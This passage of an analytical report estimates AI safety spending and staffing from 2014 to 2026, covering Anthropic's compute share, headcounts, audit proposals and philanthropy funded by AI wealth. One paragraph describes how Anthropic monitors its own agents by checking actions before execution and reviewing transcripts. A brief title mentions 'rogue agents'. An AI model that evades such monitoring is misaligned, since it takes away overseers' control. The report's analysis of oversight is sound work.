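| R&D's share of compute spending | R&D compute per year | Safety research at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $16 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 60% | $24 billion | $1.44 billion |

These yearly rates are based on one quarter and overstate what Anthropic will spend in all of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the $6.8 billion spent in 2025 implies about $27 billion for 2026, while extrapolating from the $10 billion quarter gives about $36 billion. If half goes to R&D, safety research would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion over the calendar year. If R&D's share is anywhere from 40% to 60%, the range widens to roughly $0.65 billion to $1.3 billion. These estimates assume that the July week was typical.

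The calculation also assumes that a unit of compute costs the same whoever uses it. If safety researchers mostly get older and cheaper chips, their 6% of the compute could account for less than 6% of compute spending.

None of these figures includes salaries, so a full estimate has to join the two methods:

safety spending = (staff × cost per person, without research compute) + (compute spending × R&D share × safety share)

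Assuming a salary of $300,000, doubled as in the 2023 model, every 100 safety staff add $60 million, or 5% of $1.2 billion. In 2016, when companies employed perhaps five safety researchers in total, miscounting by two people changed the industry estimate by about 40%. At Anthropic's current size, miscounting by 100 people changes the estimate by less than assuming a safety share of compute of 7% instead of 6%, which adds $200 million. At $600,000 a person, Anthropic would need 2,000 safety researchers for the staff method alone to reach $1.2 billion.

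Combining the methods counts some compute twice unless it is first removed from the cost per person. Farquhar's $300,000 was meant to cover some compute, and so was the doubling in the 2023 model. The overlap is small for a nonprofit-sized allowance, but it would be serious if the cost per person had been raised to, say, $2 million to cover a lab's chips.

### Work that is hard to classify

Anthropic's rule of excluding mixed work probably affects the estimate more than any of the uncertainties so far. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both easier to control and easier to sell, so none of that compute counts as safety under the rule. If such work took a tenth of R&D compute (a hypothetical share), it would cost $2 billion a year at the rates above. Counting all of it as safety would raise the total from $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion, and counting half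 would raise it to $2.2 billion.

The case for leaving this training out is that the company would do most of it anyway. A lab with no interest in severe risks would still want a chatbot that does what users ask and doesn't insult them. But some mixed work exists only because somebody worried about safety, and its commercial value became clear later. Excluding that work would understate the lab's spending on safety.

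Philanthropic funders have tended to count mixed work as safety work, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with its activation addition grant. Comparing their grant totals with the strict 6% figure therefore makes the lab's safety spending look smaller than it would under the funders' own rule. The strict figure still seems best as the main estimate, because a company has an obvious interest in a generous definition.

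Misuse filters raise a different problem because they aren't research. They run whenever customers use the model, so their cost grows with sales. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 4% of all its compute on them. At that share, Anthropic's filters would cost $1.6 billion a year, more than it spends on safety research. At a tenth of that share, they would cost $160 million. Only some filters fit the narrow sense of AI safety, and a company that runs a single filter for many kinds of misuse may not be able to split the cost.

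Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents are even more central to AI safety. One system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second reads finished transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week for further review, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网. This is what people usually mean by keeping AI under human control, but it is an operating cost, not research. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per check, a billion checks a month would cost $12 million a year, and at one cent they would cost $120 million. The real price depends mainly on the size of the model that does the checking.

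Both methods tend to miss security spending. Preventing the theft of a lab's best model is safety work in the narrow sense, but the security engineers who usually do it are not listed as safety researchers, and guarding a data centre uses little of its compute. The same engineers also protect customer records and payroll. Outsiders have no good way to separate these costs, so it is safer to leave security out and treat the total as somewhat low.

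### Would an audit settle it?

Dean and Larsen published their plan for auditing compute two months after Anthropic's disclosure. The records it calls for would also show what a lab spends on safety research.

A company would first log everything its chips do. The entry for a research job would show its owner, chip type, time, code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and people would each sort some of the jobs into capabilities and other work. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its own estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check it.

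The ratio used to convert hours on one chip into hours on another can substantially change the estimate of safety's share of computing. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on several kinds of chip, including Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, as co-founder Tom Brown describes in a video for investors that Willison (2026) discusses. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on an older chip while everyone else in R&D uses 900 hours on a newer one. If an hour on the older chip counts as 0.6 of an hour on the newer one, safety's share is 60 out of 960, or about 6%. If it counts as 0.3, the share is about 3%. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

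They think the basic version of the plan would be too easy to cheat. With further measures they believe the error could come down to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to evade the rules. Whether an error of 6% would swamp a safety share of 6% depends on what each is a percentage of. Using $1.2 billion as the estimate and assuming that half of all compute is R&D:

| If the 6% error is a share of | Possible safety spending |
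|---|---|
| The safety figure itself | $1.13 billion to $1.27 billion |
| All R&D compute | nothing to $2.4 billion |
| All the company's compute | nothing to $3.6 billion |

On the first reading, the error hardly matters. On either of the others, it is at least as large as the amount being measured, so the audit couldn't distinguish a lab that spends $1.2 billion on safety research from one that spends nothing. The larger errors seem more likely because the plan is meant to check whether capabilities work has fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, and an error of six percentage points is acceptable for that purpose.

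The error would probably also inflate the safety share. A company under a limit could relabel capabilities work as safety research, which would raise the safety figure directly, or run that work on outside compute that never enters the log, which would shrink the total that safety is measured against. If a tenth of R&D compute were missing from the log, a true share of 6% would appear as 6.7%. A safety share published under such a limit is therefore best read as an upper bound. Anthropic was under no limit in July 2026 and used a strict rule, so its 6% is more likely to be a lower bound.

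One part of the plan would help with estimating safety spending much more than the overall error rate implies, because it tests the small non-capabilities category directly. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from that category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If reviewers found none mislabelled, they could be about 95% confident that less than a tenth of the category's compute was mislabelled. A reported 6% would then be at least 5.4%, which is far more precise than the estimates in the last two rows of the table. The reviewers would still have to judge each project correctly from a description that the company wrote. They also wouldn't see any safety work labelled as capabilities, which is where Anthropic's rule puts most of the doubtful cases.

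### What the companies disclose

No outside party has yet checked Anthropic's figure. The company calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and would monitor these metrics as part of their job.

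Anthropic also filed the papers for its share sale in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense but not to divide it by purpose, so any safety figure in such a filing is voluntary. The figure would be more credible there than in a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose compute in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and then in their financial reports. They expect a chief executive who could be punished for a wrong number to have staff check it carefully first.

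Regular measurements would also help. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish annually, has solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of its five headings. Repeating the July measurement in each edition, over a longer period than a week, would show whether safety spending is keeping up with total spending that quadruples every year. If safety's share stayed at 6%, safety spending would quadruple too. If safety spending only doubled, its share would fall to 3%, and a company could truthfully announce record safety spending while safety became a smaller part of its work.

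Anthropic seems to be the only frontier lab to have published a share with a clear base and dates. OpenAI promised 20% of a fixed amount of compute in 2023 and has never said how much it delivered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. If half of that goes to R&D, OpenAI would spend $1.5 billion on safety compute that year at Anthropic's 6% share, or $250 million at 1%. There is no good reason to assume the two companies have the same share, and Anthropic's figure covers only one week, so it is a poor basis for an industry-wide estimate.

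Safety spending at Google DeepMind and Meta is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates the compute used by five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) from data centre power, financial filings and analysts' figures. But Google and Meta also use their chips for search, advertising and social media, and the share that goes to their AI labs is uncertain. An outsider would have to guess the lab's share of the company's compute, the R&D share of that, and safety's share of R&D. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight. For these companies, a count of safety staff is still the better starting point, even though it leaves out most of the compute.

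## 2014 to 2026: counting safety researchers

Outsiders count safety researchers because people are easier to find than budgets. Even if a company never publishes its safety spending, its researchers appear on team pages, papers and LinkedIn. A headcount also stays the same when someone leaves a nonprofit for a better-paid job at a company, while measured spending rises. But every count needs a rule about who qualifies, and the rule has differed in almost every count.

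Most counts of safety researchers use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the working time of one full-time employee, so two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one FTE.

### From a dozen researchers to about 400

At the end of 2016, the best-known technical safety groups had about a dozen researchers in total. Seven were research fellows at MIRI, and the rest were the few full-time equivalents that Farquhar's funding estimate listed at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. The DeepMind figure was based on hiring anecdotes that the company had not confirmed. This count excludes FHI and the academics on FLI grants, so the whole field was larger.

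80,000 Hours first estimated the field at around 300 people in its guide *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. On 19 December 2022 it raised the figure to 400, explaining that the change reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field. The 400 covers people working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

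The figure of 400 combines three estimates. The first is based on the staff listed for each organisation in AI Watch, a database of people and groups in the field. The second is adapted from an earlier estimate that includes a share of ordinary academic computer science. The third is adapted from a 2022 list of organisations by Stephen McAleese, who has since made the most detailed count.

| Estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
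|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| Estimate including academic work | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 | 81 | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, and it gives a single high number less weight than an ordinary average would. The two estimates built from lists of organisations are both about 350. The one that includes academic work is nearly twice as high, so the published 400 is largely a compromise about how many academics to count.

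McAleese's 2022 total was also about 400 FTEs, 300 technical and 100 non-technical. It doesn't independently confirm 80,000 Hours' estimate, because McAleese's list was one of that estimate's three inputs. Some people have also misdated the 400 figure to 2020.

80,000 Hours separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, with a range of 2 to 2,357. Including them would triple the estimated size of the field. The organization spent about two days on these estimates and saw little point in spending more, because the conclusion it cared about, that very few people worked on the problem, would hold even if the numbers were far off.

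### McAleese's 2025 list

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 altogether. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then made an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs in each from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its output.

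The rows of the technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* add up to 629 FTEs, including 25 at three organisations that had closed by 2025, which leaves 604 active FTEs. The total printed under the table, 645, is left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice. That version gave 620 active FTEs, so both 604 and 620 are in circulation. The non-technical rows add up to 489, which the summary rounds to 500.

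The list is a poor guide to earlier years because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it was founded. In the model, DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards and OpenAI has 15 from 2016, whereas Farquhar had found about five at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain combined. The model's total for 2016 is over 100, while McAleese's 2022 version, which assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, had fewer than 50. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high.

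Overestimating the number of researchers in the early years makes later growth look slower. McAleese's curve gives 21% a year for technical staff, and another reader contrasted this with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year among capabilities researchers. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, repeats the comparison as evidence of a widening gap. If there were 50 safety researchers in 2015, reaching 604 in 2025 took growth of 28% a year; if there were 30, it took 35%. The 35% is probably too high, because the guess of 30 used a stricter definition than the 604, but the difference between the two groups' growth rates may be much smaller than it looks.

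### Why the counts disagree

Ten people who each spend a fifth of their time on safety count as two full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese's list is in FTEs, but its sources are mostly team pages, which show the number of people. For broad institutes, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected to the centre's entry of 25 FTEs because only perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. By that reasoning, the entry should be about six.

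Readers named groups missing from the list that McAleese had never come across, and one suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at university programmes with "responsible AI" in their names. Another noted that McAleese had revised all the historical totals upward since 2022. If the pattern held, this reader argued, the 2025 count was 50% to 100% too low, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from the new assumption about constant staff numbers, which weakens the argument. Still, most of the other corrections would also raise the count. For example, a reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, against 30 on the list.

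A commenter who does technical safety research at a university said that much of the work happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and that the total should be labelled "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese accepted this. The count leaves out someone who spends half their time on alignment and half testing language models on ordinary benchmarks, although they contribute half an FTE. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours later estimated the field at several thousand people by counting more academics and company staff.

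In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers with "AI governance" as a label on their Google Scholar profiles, and by 2025 there were more than 300. The non-technical organisations grew by about 30% a year, which would have raised the count to only about 100. Most of the difference is probably academics who added the label to existing work or moved from neighbouring subjects, though some will be new people outside the listed organisations.

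Companies may use "safety" in job advertisements for quite different kinds of work. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an analysis of vacancies, found that Anthropic had the most open safety jobs, many of them for engineers who build safeguards into its products. OpenAI's safety vacancies were for traditional security. A count by title would include both sets of jobs, though neither is alignment research.

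### OpenAI counted two ways

McAleese's list gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs and 10 in governance. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200 safety staff there.

The larger figure comes from the main headcount of 2026 so far. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives what it calls a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading labs and concludes that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. xAI has two or three of them. Subtracting those and OpenAI's staff leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, compared with 80 in McAleese's count.

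Growth alone can't explain the difference at OpenAI. At McAleese's rate of 21% a year, 15 people would have become 16 or 17 by the time of Olson's column. The rest must come from different definitions. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability and estimated their size partly from their publications. Olson counted safety roles, and Mentat complains that the column never defines them.

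An invented breakdown shows how one company could produce both numbers:

| Type of work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 15 |
| Policy and governance | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 25 |
| Filters and monitoring for misuse | 60 |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | 50 |
| Fraud, account abuse and child protection | 40 |
| Total | 200 |

Counting only alignment researchers would give 15, while counting everyone with safety in their job description would give 200. The narrow sense of AI safety gives at least 50, plus however many of the 110 people working on filters and refusals deal with severe harms. Those 110 are the hardest to classify because one person may train a model both to refuse requests for nerve agents and to stop insulting customers, under a single job title and salary.

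OpenAI's numbers fit this picture. More than a hundred people were working on current models in 2023, by Leike's account, and the Superalignment team had about 25 people left at its end. The narrow and broad counts can also move in opposite directions. To use invented numbers, if 12 of 25 long-term researchers left in an exodus like the one Goldman reported, while the company hired 30 people to work on filters, the narrow count would fall by about half and the broad count would rise.

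McAleese's reliance on published work may also have lowered the figure for OpenAI, because this method undercounts researchers at labs that publish little. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023 but only 59 research posts from OpenAI since 2016.

As a count of OpenAI's staff working on AI safety in the narrow sense, 15 is almost certainly too low and 200 is probably too high. Olson's figure still seems more useful for comparing the four labs' priorities, because Olson tried to apply one standard to all of them. But the share of staff working on safety also depends on total headcount. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share of its employees would fall by almost half.

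### Who employs them

McAleese sorted organisations by research topic. Sorting the same organisations by type of employer gives this split for 2025, in FTEs:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 254 | 316 | 570 | 52% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Companies | 163 | 20 | 183 | 17% |
| Governments | 51 | 100 | 151 | 14% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

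Some classifications are a matter of judgement. Two Chinese bodies with 15 FTEs in total are counted as government, and a few small research groups could be counted as either companies or nonprofits, but reclassifying them would change the shares by only one or two percentage points.

Frontier labs employ 90 of the 163 technical staff at companies, and the interpretability start-up Goodfire employs another 29. The nonprofit total includes organisations that mostly support other people's research, such as MATS, a training programme with 20 FTEs.

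The government figure is probably out of date, because McAleese gives the UK's AI Security Institute 50 technical FTEs and it had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. The non-technical list omits Anthropic, which also does policy work. The company share is the least certain. Replacing McAleese's 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 raises it from 17% of the field to 33%, assuming nobody else hired between the two counts.

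The table groups researchers by where they work, not by who funds them. Donors fund most of the 570 people at nonprofits, and outside grants fund many of those at universities, so philanthropy supports a larger share of researchers than any single row shows.

Money appears to be split very differently from headcount. Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs on the list, less than 4% of the field, but its safety compute alone may cost $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in 2026. That is at least seven times the $111 million in one tally of outside safety funding for 2024. The lower figure works out to $20 million for each of the 40 people, which is hard to believe even for a lab with a great deal of compute. Part of the explanation must be that far more than 40 people at Anthropic use that compute. But even with 200 people, the figure would be $4 million each, far more than any nonprofit or university spends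 on a researcher.

Companies therefore account for a much smaller share of safety researchers than of safety spending. The gap was smaller in 2016, when companies employed perhaps five of the dozen or so researchers at the best-known technical groups and paid for about 24% of the whole field's spending.

### When AI leads part of the research

All these counts include only human researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude already led 26% of its AI R&D work.

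Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers who do as much work as before, and AI leads 26% of the lab's safety work. The researchers then account for the other 74%, so the total is about what 135 people would have done without AI. A headcount leaves out the equivalent of 35 researchers. Anthropic's 26% covers all its R&D, however, and the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

The figure of 35 could easily be too high. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Agents might run a thousand small experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. They would then lead a large share of the work but add a much smaller share of the value.

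It could also be too few, because people use AI in the work they lead themselves. METR examined Anthropic's overall pace in October 2026 and found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If safety research had sped up as much, 100 researchers would be doing the work of 200. The public can't check METR's evidence very closely. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the evidence had several plausible readings, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

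One Anthropic experiment directly compared AI agents with people on safety research. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap the project aimed to close, while two human researchers working for a week recovered 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A list like McAleese's would count the two people and none of the agents. The experiment had a clear score to aim at, which suits agents well, but much of alignment research has no such score. Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, but The Next Web also reports that in a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher, its success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

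AI-led research also makes headcounts harder to compare between employers. A university group of ten with a small compute budget and a lab team of ten that directs hundreds of agents both count as ten FTEs. Because the labs build the agents and can run them at cost, their share of researchers probably understates their share of the work, and by a wider margin each year.

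## 2025 to 2026: philanthropy grows on wealth made in AI

The donors who support most nonprofit safety researchers increased their budgets quickly in 2025 and 2026. By the end of 2026, much of the money they expected to give was in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. Published totals for these years combine grants with plans and pledges, and most cover many causes besides AI safety.

### Coefficient Giving

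Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Cari Tuna, the organisation's co-founder and chair, said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that over $200 million of this came from donors other than her and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. She said the new name marked the change to an organisation that openly serves many donors.

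AI safety's part of the $1 billion was probably between $110 million and $280 million, though the figure is uncertain because some grants are not public. AI received 11% of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2022, and the same share in 2025 would be $110 million. But Coefficient's AI fund lists 184 public grants for 2025, up from 47 in 2022. If the 2025 grants averaged about $1.5 million, as in 2022, they would total roughly $280 million. They may well be smaller, since Coefficient also pays individuals to retrain for work in the field.

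Redwood Research received $36.6 million from one of those grants in November 2025, more than the $26.7 million it received from its three large grants in 2021 and 2022.

Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of this is a $1 billion allocation to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, roughly what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Coefficient described the increase in its total giving as a one-off surge. Funding for AI safety may still have grown, but the $2 billion total is poor evidence of that. By the middle of the year the AI fund listed only 46 grants for 2026, though the public list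 may lag behind the payments.

### Longview, Macroscopic and Tallinn's funds

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs a few funds of its own. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The running total for AI risk on its website then rose by $177 million in six months, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that rate, the increase for all of 2026 would be $354 million.

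This estimate is uncertain. A single large donor could account for much of the first half of the year, in which case doubling that half's total would be wrong. The $89 million also looks too low, because subtracting the $60 million for 2025 leaves $29 million for the seven years before, and Longview may have moved nearly that much in 2024 alone. If older grants were added to the website late, some of the $177 million is not new. Longview's clients may also list the same gifts under their own names.

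Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than three times its 2025 total. Its AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. AI welfare falls outside AI safety in the narrow sense, and Macroscopic also funds work on animal welfare and democracy, so $100 million is best read as an upper limit on its AI safety funding.

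Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has the clearest record. It recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025. One analysis of the grantees' work estimates that $29.4 million of this, or 86%, was for AI, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million. The fund gave almost exactly the same amount for AI safety in 2023. It planned to give $20 million to $40 million in total in 2026.

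Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, uses the same method of combining evaluators' estimates, but intends to run four rounds a year and ask less of applicants. Its first round was to distribute about $20 million. Four rounds of that size would total about $80 million a year, though one planned round is weak evidence for a yearly rate. Its backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so adding its grants to theirs could count the same money twice.

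| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | AI safety's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | $2 billion, on track | perhaps $110 million to $280 million in 2025 |
| Longview | over $60 million | $177 million by June, perhaps with older grants | most of it |
| Macroscopic | under $33 million | up to $100 million, planned | unclear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million recommended | $20 million to $40 million, planned | $29 million in 2025 |
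| Lightcone Commons | did not exist | about $20 million, first round | probably most of it |

Coefficient, Macroscopic and Tallinn had all been giving for years, so the growth by mid-2026 came mainly from people who already cared about AI safety. The largest new funder is OpenAI's foundation.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's board and holds 26% of its shares, worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, Axios, 2026).

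The OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning ways to limit the risks of AI. Euronews (2025) reported that it had not said how quickly it would pay the money out. Taylor (2026), the Foundation's chair, later wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. That $1 billion is 0.8% of the value of the Foundation's shares. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to pay out, even if nothing went to the other programmes.

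The Foundation's announcements up to October 2026 add up to about $455 million:

| Announced | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 208 community nonprofits | $40.5 million |
| Spring 2026 | second wave of the same fund | $9.5 million |
| April 2026 | life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| June 2026 | AI resilience, not yet final | over $130 million |
| September 2026 | public datasets for health research | over $125 million |
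| October 2026 | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

Neither the community grants nor the health datasets count as AI safety, even in the broad sense. The grants come from the People-First AI Fund and are unrestricted, so recipients can choose whether to spend them on trying out AI tools. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* covers the first two waves, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the latest recipients, including a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes datasets, including one meant to help AI models predict how drugs spread through the body.

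That leaves the $130 million for AI resilience. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, names four areas:

- biosecurity, such as detecting outbreaks early and cleaning indoor air;
- cybersecurity for organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves;
- the safety of AI models;
- the effects of AI on young people.

Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, does not divide the money among its areas. Under the rule that excluded the British Treasury's spending on biosecurity and cyberdefence, only model safety clearly fits the narrow sense of AI safety. An equal split would give it about $32 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI in 2025. It could easily get less, because protective equipment and medical countermeasures cost more than research papers.

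There are also signs that the model safety programme started slowly. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* is for a "founding grantmaker" to fund independent tests of models, industry standards, and research on interpreting, aligning and controlling AI. In late September the most recent item on AI resilience on the Foundation's website was still Zaremba's essay from June. A reasonable middle figure for model safety in 2026 is $32 million, with a range from almost nothing to $130 million. The $32 million is a commitment, since the grants were not final in June.

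### Pledges from Anthropic and its staff

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Three groups of its shares are now meant for charity.

The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have all promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share. The company's own gift is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches each one with up to three of its own. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share.

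| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112 billion | part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | no timetable |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | about $66 billion | mostly spring 2027 |

These amounts are neither grants nor firm commitments. The share filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can later recommend grants. US law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum each year, so a gift can count as complete years before a charity receives any of it.

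The value of these commitments also depends on the share price. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the staff pledges and the match lost $12 billion in value between the first day of trading and the following Monday, when the shares closed at $87.64. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders' pledge was worth $79 billion in October at the latest private price. In November it was worth $112 billion.

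Probably little of the Public Benefit Fund will go to AI safety. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says its research on safety and interpretability has commercial as well as public value, so it will keep that work inside the company. The fund is for other kinds of giving, and Anthropic's example is help for workers who lose out to AI.

The founders and staff are more likely to pay for safety work. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of them have close ties to effective altruism, which has long favoured AI safety but also favours other causes. Fore's *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (2026) reports that donors tied to the AI industry gave about that much to farm-animal causes in the first seven months of 2026, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI in the whole of 2025. Amodei has linked the founders' pledge to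 the danger of extreme concentration of wealth, a different problem from the ones AI safety researchers work on.

Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than most foundations grant for AI policy in a year, but it is political spending by the company, so it seems best to leave it out of a count of research funding.

### Berger's projection of $40 billion a year

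Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the new wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, a figure that covers all causes. It comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who in May 2026 put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

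Berger attached two conditions, that both companies list their shares and that donors really do spend 10% a year. Anthropic has now listed, and OpenAI is still preparing to. The assets have also held up so far. At $83 a share, the three Anthropic sources in the table come to $248 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake brings the total to $378 billion. (Ransohoff's total could not include the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October.)

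The assumption that 10% of the assets will be spent each year is the weaker one. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a third of the assets and plans to spend less than 1% of its stake in a year. If its spending stayed at $1 billion a year, the Public Benefit Fund paid nothing, and the founders and staff spent 10% a year, the total would be about $19 billion, half of Berger's figure. Spending couldn't reach even that level until the founders are free to sell or give away most of their shares. But TNW notes that Ransohoff's own figure approaches $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors pay out faster.

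American donors gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $40 billion would add about 6%. If 1% of that $40 billion went to AI safety, it would be $400 million, more than three times the $111 million tally of outside safety funding for 2024. If 0.1% did, it would be $40 million, about as much as a second Survival and Flourishing Fund would add. Nobody has good evidence on which share is closer to what AI safety would get.

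Ransohoff counted OpenAI's contribution only through the Foundation, so any gifts from people who made money on OpenAI shares, including its founders and staff, would be additional.

### Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told the New York Times (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They can't spend the gains on themselves, but a rise in the stake's value can still lead to larger grants.

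Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims in a social media post that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds the stock and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. By Bass's account, the stake was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These numbers need confirming. If they are right, spending a tenth of the stake each year would provide $770 million, much more than Coefficient probably gave to AI safety in 2025.

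Tallinn's holding in Anthropic is harder to value. He means to spend the proceeds on safety, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants stayed at about $30 million between 2023 and 2025, even as Anthropic grew enormously. Grants may have stayed flat because private shares are hard to sell, in which case they could rise after the restrictions on selling end in 2027.

### Philanthropic money or company money?

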